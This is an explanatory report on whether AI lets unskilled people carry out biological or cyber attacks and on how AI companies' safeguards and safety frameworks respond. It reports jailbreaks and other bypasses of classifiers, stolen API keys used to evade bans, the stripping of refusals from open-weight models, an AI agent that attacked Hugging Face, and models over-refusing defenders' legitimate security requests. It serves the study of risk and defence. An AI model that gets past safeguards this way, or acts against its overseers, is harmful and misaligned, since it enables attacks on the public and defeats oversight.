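No terrorist has ever started a pandemic, which makes some combinations unlikely. If 10 people had tried every year, each with a 1% chance of success, there would have been only about a 5% chance that all of them would fail for 30 years. The number of capable people who tried, or their chance of success, was therefore probably lower. This makes the top row a more plausible starting point for biology than the bottom one, though a 5% chance of a million deaths would still be a very serious risk.

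### Motive and ability

Nobody knows how many people want to kill on a large scale, but some do. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, and Amodei points out that it failed even though a senior member had trained in virology at Kyoto University. The cult also had the motive and some money, so its failure is good evidence that skill used to be a real barrier.

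Evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated seems to contradict the claim that people rarely have both the skill and the motive to attack. Amodei replies that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed will mostly be skilled, even if few of those who want to attack are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 would-be attackers are skilled and succeed 10% of the time, while the other 9,900 succeed once in 10,000 attempts. If each tries once, about 10 skilled attackers and one unskilled attacker would succeed, so 91% of successful attackers would come from 1% of the group.

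This reply answers the objection without proving that skilled people are less likely to want to kill, which the argument doesn't require. Even if skill and motive were unrelated, most would-be attackers would lack the skill because few people have it. If Schneier is right that long training also teaches people a moral code, AI adds to the danger by making the training unnecessary.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who gain the ability may not use it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It would also take months of patient work, even with a model's guidance. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because patient terrorists exist and motives change. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shooters became more common later, without any new technology to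 explain it. He attributes this shift to murderers copying each other. Bostrom likewise expects one spectacular attack to give others the same idea.

Amodei would bet that an attack won't happen immediately once one becomes widely possible. If he and Bostrom are right about imitation, a few years without an attack after the ability spreads would be only weak evidence of safety, because one attack could quickly raise the share of capable people who try.

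AI has probably also not raised ability in biology by anything close to a factor of 50. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In the example, tripling everyone's chance of success would raise expected deaths as much as going from 10 attackers to 30. In the Active Site trial, which used models from the same period, about as many novices finished the laboratory work without AI as with it.

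By January 2026 Amodei believed that models without safeguards were close to being able to help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology produce a weapon. That would greatly increase the number of people capable of producing one, but a person with such a degree is still quite different from the undisciplined loner in his argument.

### Two hackers and 100,000 passwords

Hackers have been short of time as well as skill. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, illustrates this with the 2016 theft of data from the ride-hailing company Uber. Two men hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked login details, and found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the organisations they could now access by the popularity of their websites and started at the top, with Uber. Sanabria says they had time to use only one other set of login details before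 they were arrested.

Each victim took a lot of work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy* (2019), the pair gave Uber's login details to a more proficient hacker, who found the files containing 57 million user records. They then negotiated for three weeks before Uber paid them $100,000. At three weeks per victim, extorting 1,000 companies would take about 58 years. Companies further down the list were safe partly because nobody had time to extort them. According to Courthouse News, one of the men later testified that they hadn't set out to attack any particular company.

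The two men were probably limited by more than labour. Uber identified both of them in January 2017 and sent someone to meet each one. That same month, the men stopped writing to LinkedIn, which owned their other known victim, Lynda.com. The charges they admitted date from October 2019, so fear of exposure may have stopped them well before any arrest. An agent could do the searching and much of the negotiating, but its user could still get caught.

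Newer evidence suggests that the labour limit is disappearing. Sanabria describes research by the consulting firm NorForge on criminals who used Cairn, the free attack harness, and left their control panels open to the internet. Some of them typed goals of only two or three words, such as an order to fetch credit cards, and Cairn found some cards. About 90% of the attacks failed, but each target cost $4.17 to attack, or roughly $50 per successful break-in. These criminals seem to have known almost nothing about hacking, which makes them better evidence about novices than most users of such tools.

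### Which shortage AI removes

Making one part of an attack easier doesn't always lead to more attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a method for finding the parts where it would. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. For each stage, they asked how much time, effort and knowledge an attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. A stage is a bottleneck if it takes a lot of time, effort or knowledge, or if most attackers fail at it. They argue that the main danger from AI is that it could suddenly make these stages much easier.

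Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent writing an exploit. If AI cuts those 80 hours to almost nothing, the attacker can carry out about five times as many attacks in the same time. If writing the exploit took only 20 of the 100 hours, the same AI would allow about 1.25 times as many.

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, may be a case where AI improved a stage that wasn't the main constraint on attackers. ChatGPT could write fluent emails from November 2022, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that the FBI's complaints centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. A separate industry count fell sharply that year, apparently because a service that gave away free web addresses had shut down. The supply of web addresses may therefore have limited attackers more than the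 quality of their writing did. Some scammers may even prefer badly written emails, because only the most gullible people reply to implausible ones.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that a model's ability is a poor measure of risk unless attackers have reasons to use it. They expect attackers to adopt AI if it cuts costs, reaches more victims, requires little expertise or gets past defences. They also say that adoption might simply be slow. Their data end before agents became good at hacking, and an agent that breaks into networks by itself is far more useful to attackers than a chatbot that writes emails. The spread of Artex in autumn 2026 suggests that attackers recognised this. There is no comparable record of attackers adopting AI for biological weapons.

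AI could also give more people a reason to commit ordinary cybercrime. The University of Edinburgh reports that many members of the cybercrime communities its researchers studied feared losing their day jobs in IT to AI, which could push them towards more crime.

### Estimates for nine kinds of attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the annual damage from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success in dollars. Their nine scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs. For each, they estimated the damage without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with AI that could reliably solve every task in two security benchmarks, one of them Cybench.

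The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's invoice fraud. The stronger AI raised it considerably further. No single factor, including growth in the number of attackers, was consistently the main cause. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. In the two ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but had little effect on the number targeting large ones.

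These estimates are much weaker evidence than a trial would be. Nine human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. For ransomware, which both covered, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were much larger than the model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The model's estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low as well. In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the damage, part of the reduction came from the model giving narrower ranges than the original data. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

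The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the models and that defenders don't respond, which would make the estimates too high. They also don't separately model rare, extreme losses, which could make them too low. The method has trouble with kinds of attack that have never happened, such as Murray and colleagues' example of script kiddies attacking a uranium processing plant. The current number of such attacks is presumably zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Yet Amodei and Bostrom worry about exactly this kind of case, in which an unskilled person does something that only experts could do before.

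### Many crimes or one catastrophe

Bostrom distinguishes two ways a technology could let individuals devastate civilisation. It could make moderate harm extremely easy, so that a great many people cause it, or make extreme harm moderately easy, so that one group is enough. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last no more than a few years.

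Cybercrime mostly resembles the first kind, and it is still far from devastating civilisation. Bostrom's threshold for that is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so even a tenfold increase in cybercrime would cost only a few per cent of output. That would ruin many people and companies but fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

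A cyber catastrophe would more plausibly come from an attack on something many people depend on at once, such as electricity. In Murray and colleagues' largest infrastructure scenario, attackers cut off power to about a million customers. The researchers assign this attack to leading state-level groups, not novices.

Biology differs from hacking because a contagious pathogen copies itself. The two men who robbed Uber needed weeks of work for each new victim, but someone who releases a pathogen needs to do no further work as it spreads. This is much of why Amodei worries more about biology than hacking, which he thinks is far less likely to kill people on a large scale.

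The evidence that AI helps novices is strongest in hacking, so a larger pool of capable users is already likely to mean more cybercrime, though a single successful attack usually does limited damage. The effect on the risk of catastrophe depends mainly on how soon models can get novices through laboratory work. A single success there could be catastrophic, but the evidence that AI helps novices with this work is much weaker.

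### Defenders with the same models

Defenders gain from AI too. Schneier argues that nobody can build a model that repairs software flaws but can't exploit them, because both tasks take the same knowledge. A software company's repair can protect every customer who installs it. Defenders can also get a new model before attackers do, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing. In the summer of 2026, the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to use AI to find flaws earlier, notice unusual activity and respond faster. Amodei thinks defence against hacking could keep up with attack, or overtake it, with enough investment.

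Defence would have to improve a great deal, though. If the number of attackers grows fiftyfold, defenders must cut each attacker's chance of success to a fiftieth of what it was to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

Slow patching makes this harder. Suppose a company installs updates once a month, and repairs come out at random times in between. If attackers need three weeks to turn a repair into an exploit, the company is exposed for an average of 1.4 days per flaw. If AI lets them do it in six hours, the average exposure rises to nearly 15 days, about eleven times as long, and a monthly schedule that used to be fairly safe no longer is.

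Many organisations also leave simple flaws open for years. Most of the flaws Cairn exploited in NorForge's research were easy to prevent, and Sanabria says they persist because companies have too little incentive to write secure code. The five countries' advice was mostly old. Schneier says a congressional hearing covered the same measures in 1998.

Defence is even harder in biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, while governments have to organise detection, treatment and vaccination for large populations. AI may help scientists design a vaccine faster, but people still have to manufacture and administer it, and much of the damage could happen before then. Amodei suggests monitoring for outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment and faster vaccine development, though he currently has limited hopes for them. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes once protection becomes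 good and cheap enough. A company can do much to protect its own computers by installing updates promptly, but protection against a pandemic requires years of public investment before an attack.

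## Can safeguards stop malicious users without blocking everyone else?

AI companies can try to stop their models from helping attackers. To do this, their safeguards have to distinguish malicious users from honest ones, but a short, ordinary request reveals little about the user's purpose. Someone who asks a model to look for security flaws in a company's code may work for the company or may be planning to break into its systems.

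In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can reliably work out a user's intent from the request alone. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, with different introductions. All three models refused one request and complied with the other.

Linder and colleagues propose that developers judge an answer by what it would accomplish, regardless of what the user says it is for. For example, finding flaws in a program is a small part of an attack, writing exploits for them is a much larger part, and running those exploits against real targets is most of it. Their method also rates the possible harm, the expertise the answer demonstrates, its value to defenders and how often honest users make similar requests. But an answer that saves a criminal years of training does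 the same for an inexperienced defender, so someone still has to decide whether stopping the criminal matters more than helping the defender.

### When most of the people flagged are honest

Malicious users are probably a small minority, so even a fairly accurate filter can flag more honest people than malicious ones. Suppose a million people ask a model for help with security work, and 1,000 of them are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones would flag 950 malicious users and 19,980 honest ones, so more than 95% of the people it flags would be honest.

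| Filter | Malicious people flagged | Honest people flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 990 | 99,900 | 1% |
| More accurate: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |

The stricter filter catches 40 more malicious users but also blocks about 80,000 more honest ones, or 2,000 for each extra malicious user caught. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of malicious users. If it were one in a hundred, about a third of the people the first filter flags would be malicious.

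### Refusals

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this blocks defenders, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which students protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests that contained words such as "exploit" and 11.2% for the rest.

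Models refused most often when students wanted to tighten a system's security settings (43.8%) or analyse malicious software (34.3%). They refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the others, perhaps because they had learned to associate such claims with trickery. There is good reason to be cautious about these claims, since anybody can type that they have permission.

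The three models were from 2024, and the researchers counted vague advice as a refusal, so the figures probably overstate how often newer models refuse defenders. Models can also fail to refuse malicious users. The attacker in the OALABS logs received only ten refusals in more than 1,000 sessions.

### Classifiers

Companies also run *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model, and can choose how cautious it is. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

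Anthropic calls one such system *Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage version that adds about 3.5% to the computing needed to run the model. In Anthropic's trial on a month of real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Testers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a way around safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. They found none that got answers to all eight test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

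The low refusal rate is an average across all Claude users, most of whom never ask about anything dangerous. If one request in 100 came from a sensitive field and all the refusals fell there, people in that field would have 5% of their requests refused.

By late 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the best systems had become much harder to jailbreak. To get past safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes and a published method for one model, but more than seven hours and a new method for another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Good safeguards therefore restore some of the need for expertise, at least until someone publishes a method that beginners can copy.

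Progress has been uneven outside biology. AISI often found safeguards in other fields much easier to get past, and basic, widely known methods worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably better protected, so the difference seems to depend mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards. According to the summary site ThreatCluster, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that method, but it may not stop other methods.

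A better classifier can block fewer honest users without letting more malicious ones through. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong. Outsiders can notice fewer blocks, but they would have to try misusing the model to check Anthropic's claim.

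### Watching accounts over time

Each step of an attack can look harmless by itself, so Linder and colleagues recommend adding controls that consider many requests together. Watching an account over time also reduces the base-rate problem. Suppose a filter flags half of a malicious person's requests and 2% of an honest person's, and the company investigates only accounts with at least five flags in 20 requests. If the flags were independent, the company would investigate about 994 of the 1,000 malicious people in the earlier example and about 39 of the 999,000 honest ones.

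In practice, one user's flags aren't independent of each other. A professional who tests companies' defences asks for exploits all day and would soon have five flags. Monitoring is good at clearing people who once asked an odd question, but telling a professional from a criminal requires some other method.

Monitoring also tends to catch misuse after it has happened. By the time Anthropic banned the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and informed the authorities and victims, the affiliates had already taken data from several companies. A ban can still interrupt further attacks, and the records help investigators understand what happened.

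Anthropic requires most people who get reduced security safeguards to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, which is a drawback for customers who want no records kept. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of automatic warnings, so only organisations with an exemption can get reduced safeguards there.

### Checking who the user is

When a company can't tell from a request whether the user is honest, it can ask for proof from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a security flaw is real. They must show a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie.

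Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. They must confirm that they run background checks, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation also needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. Anthropic and the US government together review the highest tier, which is for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and no tier relaxes its biology safeguards.

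OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak Trusted Access. Individuals can join its Blue tier, but only organisations can apply for Red. Approved users get fewer refusals, though still some, and only if they opt in. Blue membership alone doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, so independent researchers get the standard safeguards there. Anthropic's tier for individuals does include its Mythos models.

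Identity checks make lying harder and riskier. A criminal can easily invent a job, but would have to risk using a real passport or obtain a convincing false one. The checks also give a company a named person to investigate. But identity is only loosely related to intent. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into. If so, they could have pointed to a real record as a bug bounty hunter, one of the groups Anthropic's programme is meant for.

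The checks also favour people who are already established in the field. A capable model may let an honest beginner do an expert's work, but applicants for the higher tiers need certificates, an employer or evidence of past work. Beginners who only want to repair their own software face fewer restrictions, since anyone with an ordinary account can use Anthropic's public models to review code and fix known flaws.

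### Stolen accounts and keys

A criminal who can't pass the checks may be able to use the account of someone who has passed them. Programs usually connect to a model with an *API key*, a long password that identifies the customer to bill. Anthropic's September report describes a market in stolen keys and logged-in sessions. Thieves can sell a key or use it to run their own attacks. If they run attacks, the rightful owner is billed and appears to be the attacker.

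The French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen AI keys. ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

A stolen API key defeats bans, because the company cuts off the victim while the thief moves on to another key. It also mixes the thief's requests with an honest customer's, which makes monitoring harder. The model's refusals and classifiers still apply, but if the key belongs to a verified security team, the thief may get that team's reduced safeguards.

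The companies have responded by making access harder to steal. Anthropic requires verified users to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key like the one that worked for three weeks would stop working within a week. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys from these users. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September, individuals in OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device.

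A Russian-speaking attacker stole keys from a company that supplies AI services. The attacker then targeted about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, but every attempt failed.

### Taking hacking out of the training data

All these safeguards require the company to run the model itself. The company could instead try to build a model without the knowledge needed to do the harmful work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026.

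According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed its model getting better at hacking as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming. It then tested whether the model could write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, given the source code, a short hint, the finished program and three attempts.

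The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Further training therefore added 57.2 points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

The effect was probably small because hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill, as it did for Mythos Preview. Removing data might work better for specialised biological knowledge, which models rarely need for anything else. AISI cites early evidence that removal can keep a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but says it isn't clear how precise or effective the method is in practice.

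Moonshot says it doesn't want open models to advance the limits of AI hacking, and that some closed models released at least three months ago are still better at it than K3.1 Pro. It also argues that open models help defenders, for example in checking old code that seldom gets a security review. Maier takes this seriously but notes that nobody outside Moonshot can check a comparison based on its private test. In AISI's tests, K3.1 Pro was about level with Mythos 5.

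### A few months' head start

Safeguards on closed models limit misuse only until open-weight models with similar abilities are available. According to AISI, users can cheaply remove the refusals a developer trained into an open-weight model and switch off any classifiers that came with it. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded, or recall those copies. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from these models' hacking abilities.

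AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a perfect safeguard on a closed model could keep an ability from the public for about that long. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", time in which defenders can prepare. Imperfect safeguards give defenders less time, since some people get past them sooner.

The delay may be longer for novices. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people would have to use it through a hosting company. That company could monitor its customers and ban those who misuse the model, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but a criminal would look for a company that doesn't.

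Some people distrust the whole argument. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* describes it as a story a few leading companies tell, in which open models are dangerous and the companies' own guarded models protect everyone. These companies do profit if customers avoid open models, but AISI, a government body with no model to sell, also considers the risk real.

### How strict to be

Critics argue that strict refusals hurt defenders more than attackers. Help Net Security reports that the researchers who analysed the OALABS logs hold this view because attackers can turn to older or less restricted models. Campbell and colleagues add that a defender may have no time to rephrase a request during an attack, and that an automated defensive agent may fail to do part of its job. In June 2026, about 100 security leaders made a similar argument against the US ban on Fable 5. *100 cyber experts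 say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports their complaint that the ban disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, filled the gap.

Others prefer to start strict and loosen later. A company can relax a filter after a few weeks, but it can't undo an attack that a lax one allowed. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* quotes someone at a security start-up who thinks "it's better to catch more people than not enough" when a model is new, though it also includes a complaint that even asking for a code review set off the filters.

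How strict safeguards should be depends on the harm a request could lead to. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious and each wrongful refusal costs an honest user $20 in lost time. Refusing all 1,000 costs honest users about $20,000, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much harm. If nine in ten malicious users would get the same help from another model, refusing prevents only a tenth of the harm, so the malicious request would have to lead to about $200,000 of harm to justify it. The harm from much everyday hacking help would fall short of that, which supports the critics, but the harm from help with a pandemic pathogen would far exceed it.

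Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. It knew that many of the people affected would be legitimate users, such as biologists with ordinary questions. It accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because blocking one field let it release the model to everyone else.

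## How do safety frameworks and laws judge help to novices?

AI companies don't put safeguards as strict as Fable 5's on every model, so they have to decide which models are dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a *safety framework*, a published document that lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and states what the company will do when a model reaches it. Several of the thresholds depend on how much a model helps people who lack training. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

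### Three kinds of novice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. Anthropic last updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July, and Google last updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April.

| | OpenAI: "High" | Anthropic: "non-novel" weapons | Google: "uplift level 1" |
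|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much is too much | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
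| Compared with | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Not stated | A world without generative AI |
| What follows | Strong safeguards against misuse before release, and security against theft | Filters, vetting of exempt users, tests for jailbreaks, and security | Safeguards and security, with a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions of a novice require some technical education. Most participants in the Active Site laboratory trial would qualify, since they were mainly undergraduates with little practical experience. Zhang and colleagues had people with backgrounds in English, psychology and film answer biology questions, and those people would not qualify. A chemistry graduate might be able to complete a task with a model's help even if they could not. Google's definition is based on resources instead of knowledge, so it could include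 a virologist with no money and exclude a wealthy cult with no scientists.

None of the companies gives a number for how much help is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, points out that OpenAI's wording leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 10,000 novices who wanted to make a weapon, that could mean anywhere from one person to all 10,000. OpenAI defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but this definition doesn't specify how likely a model must make such harm.

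The measured increase in risk also depends on which earlier tools a model is compared with. Suppose that 2% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and that each of ten successive models adds 2 percentage points. The tenth model adds only 2 points compared with the ninth, but 20 compared with the 2021 tools. Comparing every model with the 2021 tools can reveal a danger that builds up gradually. It can't show whether withholding the tenth model would help, because people would still have the ninth.

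The companies consider rival models when choosing safeguards. Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

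Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful company pauses, the least careful ones set the pace. This is reasonable for any one company, but if every company makes the same argument, none of them has to pause.

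Anthropic also has a threshold for new kinds of weapon. It depends on whether a model could replace the world-leading specialist that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic estimates that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. A model could therefore remove an important shortage of expertise without helping beginners.

### Models that nobody could rule out

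Several companies have treated models as dangerous without showing that they had crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with such weapons, which Google sets slightly below the actual capability threshold.

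A model can therefore receive a High rating in biology without a finding that novices can make a weapon with it. Similarly, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop such weapons. It also says that it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hold people back. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel.

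Some of the uncertainty comes from the tests. OpenAI starts with automated tests, such as question sets, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then order slower studies, such as running laboratory trials or having specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. An internal advisory group weighs the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

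OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it. In biology, for example, models that outscored experts on written questions were much less useful to novices in a laboratory.

Anthropic no longer says in advance which tests will decide how much a model helps novices. It publishes a risk report with its evidence and reasoning every three to six months. It requires an outside review only when the report both covers a model past its threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. Strong evidence that a model helps novices would not trigger a review by itself.

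Google gives more weight to what happens after release. It uses incident data to improve its assessments, and says that safeguards should be stronger if past events suggest that people are likely to attempt misuse. Such data can reveal a danger that tests missed, but only after somebody has tried to cause harm. OpenAI says that a new kind of severe risk may require safeguards before it has caused any harm.

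### Crossing the line with Astra

OpenAI's thresholds for hacking have had the clearest consequences. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November.

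The level above High is Critical. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

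OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra broadly with stronger protections two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

The threshold influenced OpenAI, which restricted access to the model and monitored every use of it as an agent. Its newest monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. But OpenAI wrote the rule, rated the model and decided when the safeguards were good enough, so the rule could not force a longer halt than the company wanted.

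A threshold also can't help if the company misjudges a model beforehand. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July ran without this monitoring because, as Constantin reports, the company had underestimated what the agent could do.

### When the model does the work itself

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much "assistance" a novice gets from the model, which implies that the model is an adviser. Its thresholds for hacking hardly mention the user. A model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. One way to reach Critical is to be able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal".

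That is almost exactly what a high-level objective means. The threshold doesn't mention novices, but it describes a model whose user needs no knowledge of hacking. Researchers can test for this ability without recruiting anyone, by giving an agent a goal and a practice network. A success shows the ability directly, while a good score on biology questions is only indirect evidence of what a novice could do with the answers.

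Yet a threshold based on strong targets can miss a model that helps many unskilled people attack weak ones. The attacker in the OALABS logs breached at least 14 companies by giving very short instructions to two models, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High when it released the model. Anthropic, which made Claude Opus 4.5, has no threshold for hacking in its current policy.

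The frameworks are meant to prevent much larger disasters, so this is not quite a failure. It would take 100,000 such attackers, each causing $1 million of damage, to cause $100 billion. But AI agents could plausibly increase both the number of attackers and the damage each one does, and a test of what one agent can do against one network doesn't measure that.

Anthropic can still act without a threshold, as it did when it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. But without a threshold, outsiders have no published standard to hold the company to.

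In biology, OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that acts as an operator. A model can reach this level by completing the full process of making a dangerous agent, using connected equipment, "without human intervention". This requirement is oddly strict. In the automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, people still restocked supplies and dealt with faulty equipment. If a model could make a known pathogen in a similar laboratory with a novice doing those chores, it would not meet the requirement, even though the novice would need little knowledge of biology. The model would still count as High, so OpenAI could release it with safeguards instead of halting its development. A better test would be based on what the people involved need to know.

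Anthropic's and Google's wording is better suited to the shift from models that give advice to models that do the work, because it covers both. Anthropic asks whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and Google asks how much harm a model adds.

The evidence behind a rating goes out of date faster than the wording of the framework or law. RAND's chatbot trial, for example, became outdated once an agent could finish the same exercises. With an agent, a novice's chance of success is roughly the chance of getting it running with a sensible goal, multiplied by the chance that it finishes the job. If 60% of novices manage the set-up and the agent succeeds in 70% of runs, about 42% of novices succeed. Agent tests measure only the agent's success rate, and question sets measure neither rate.

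### Barriers to entry in law

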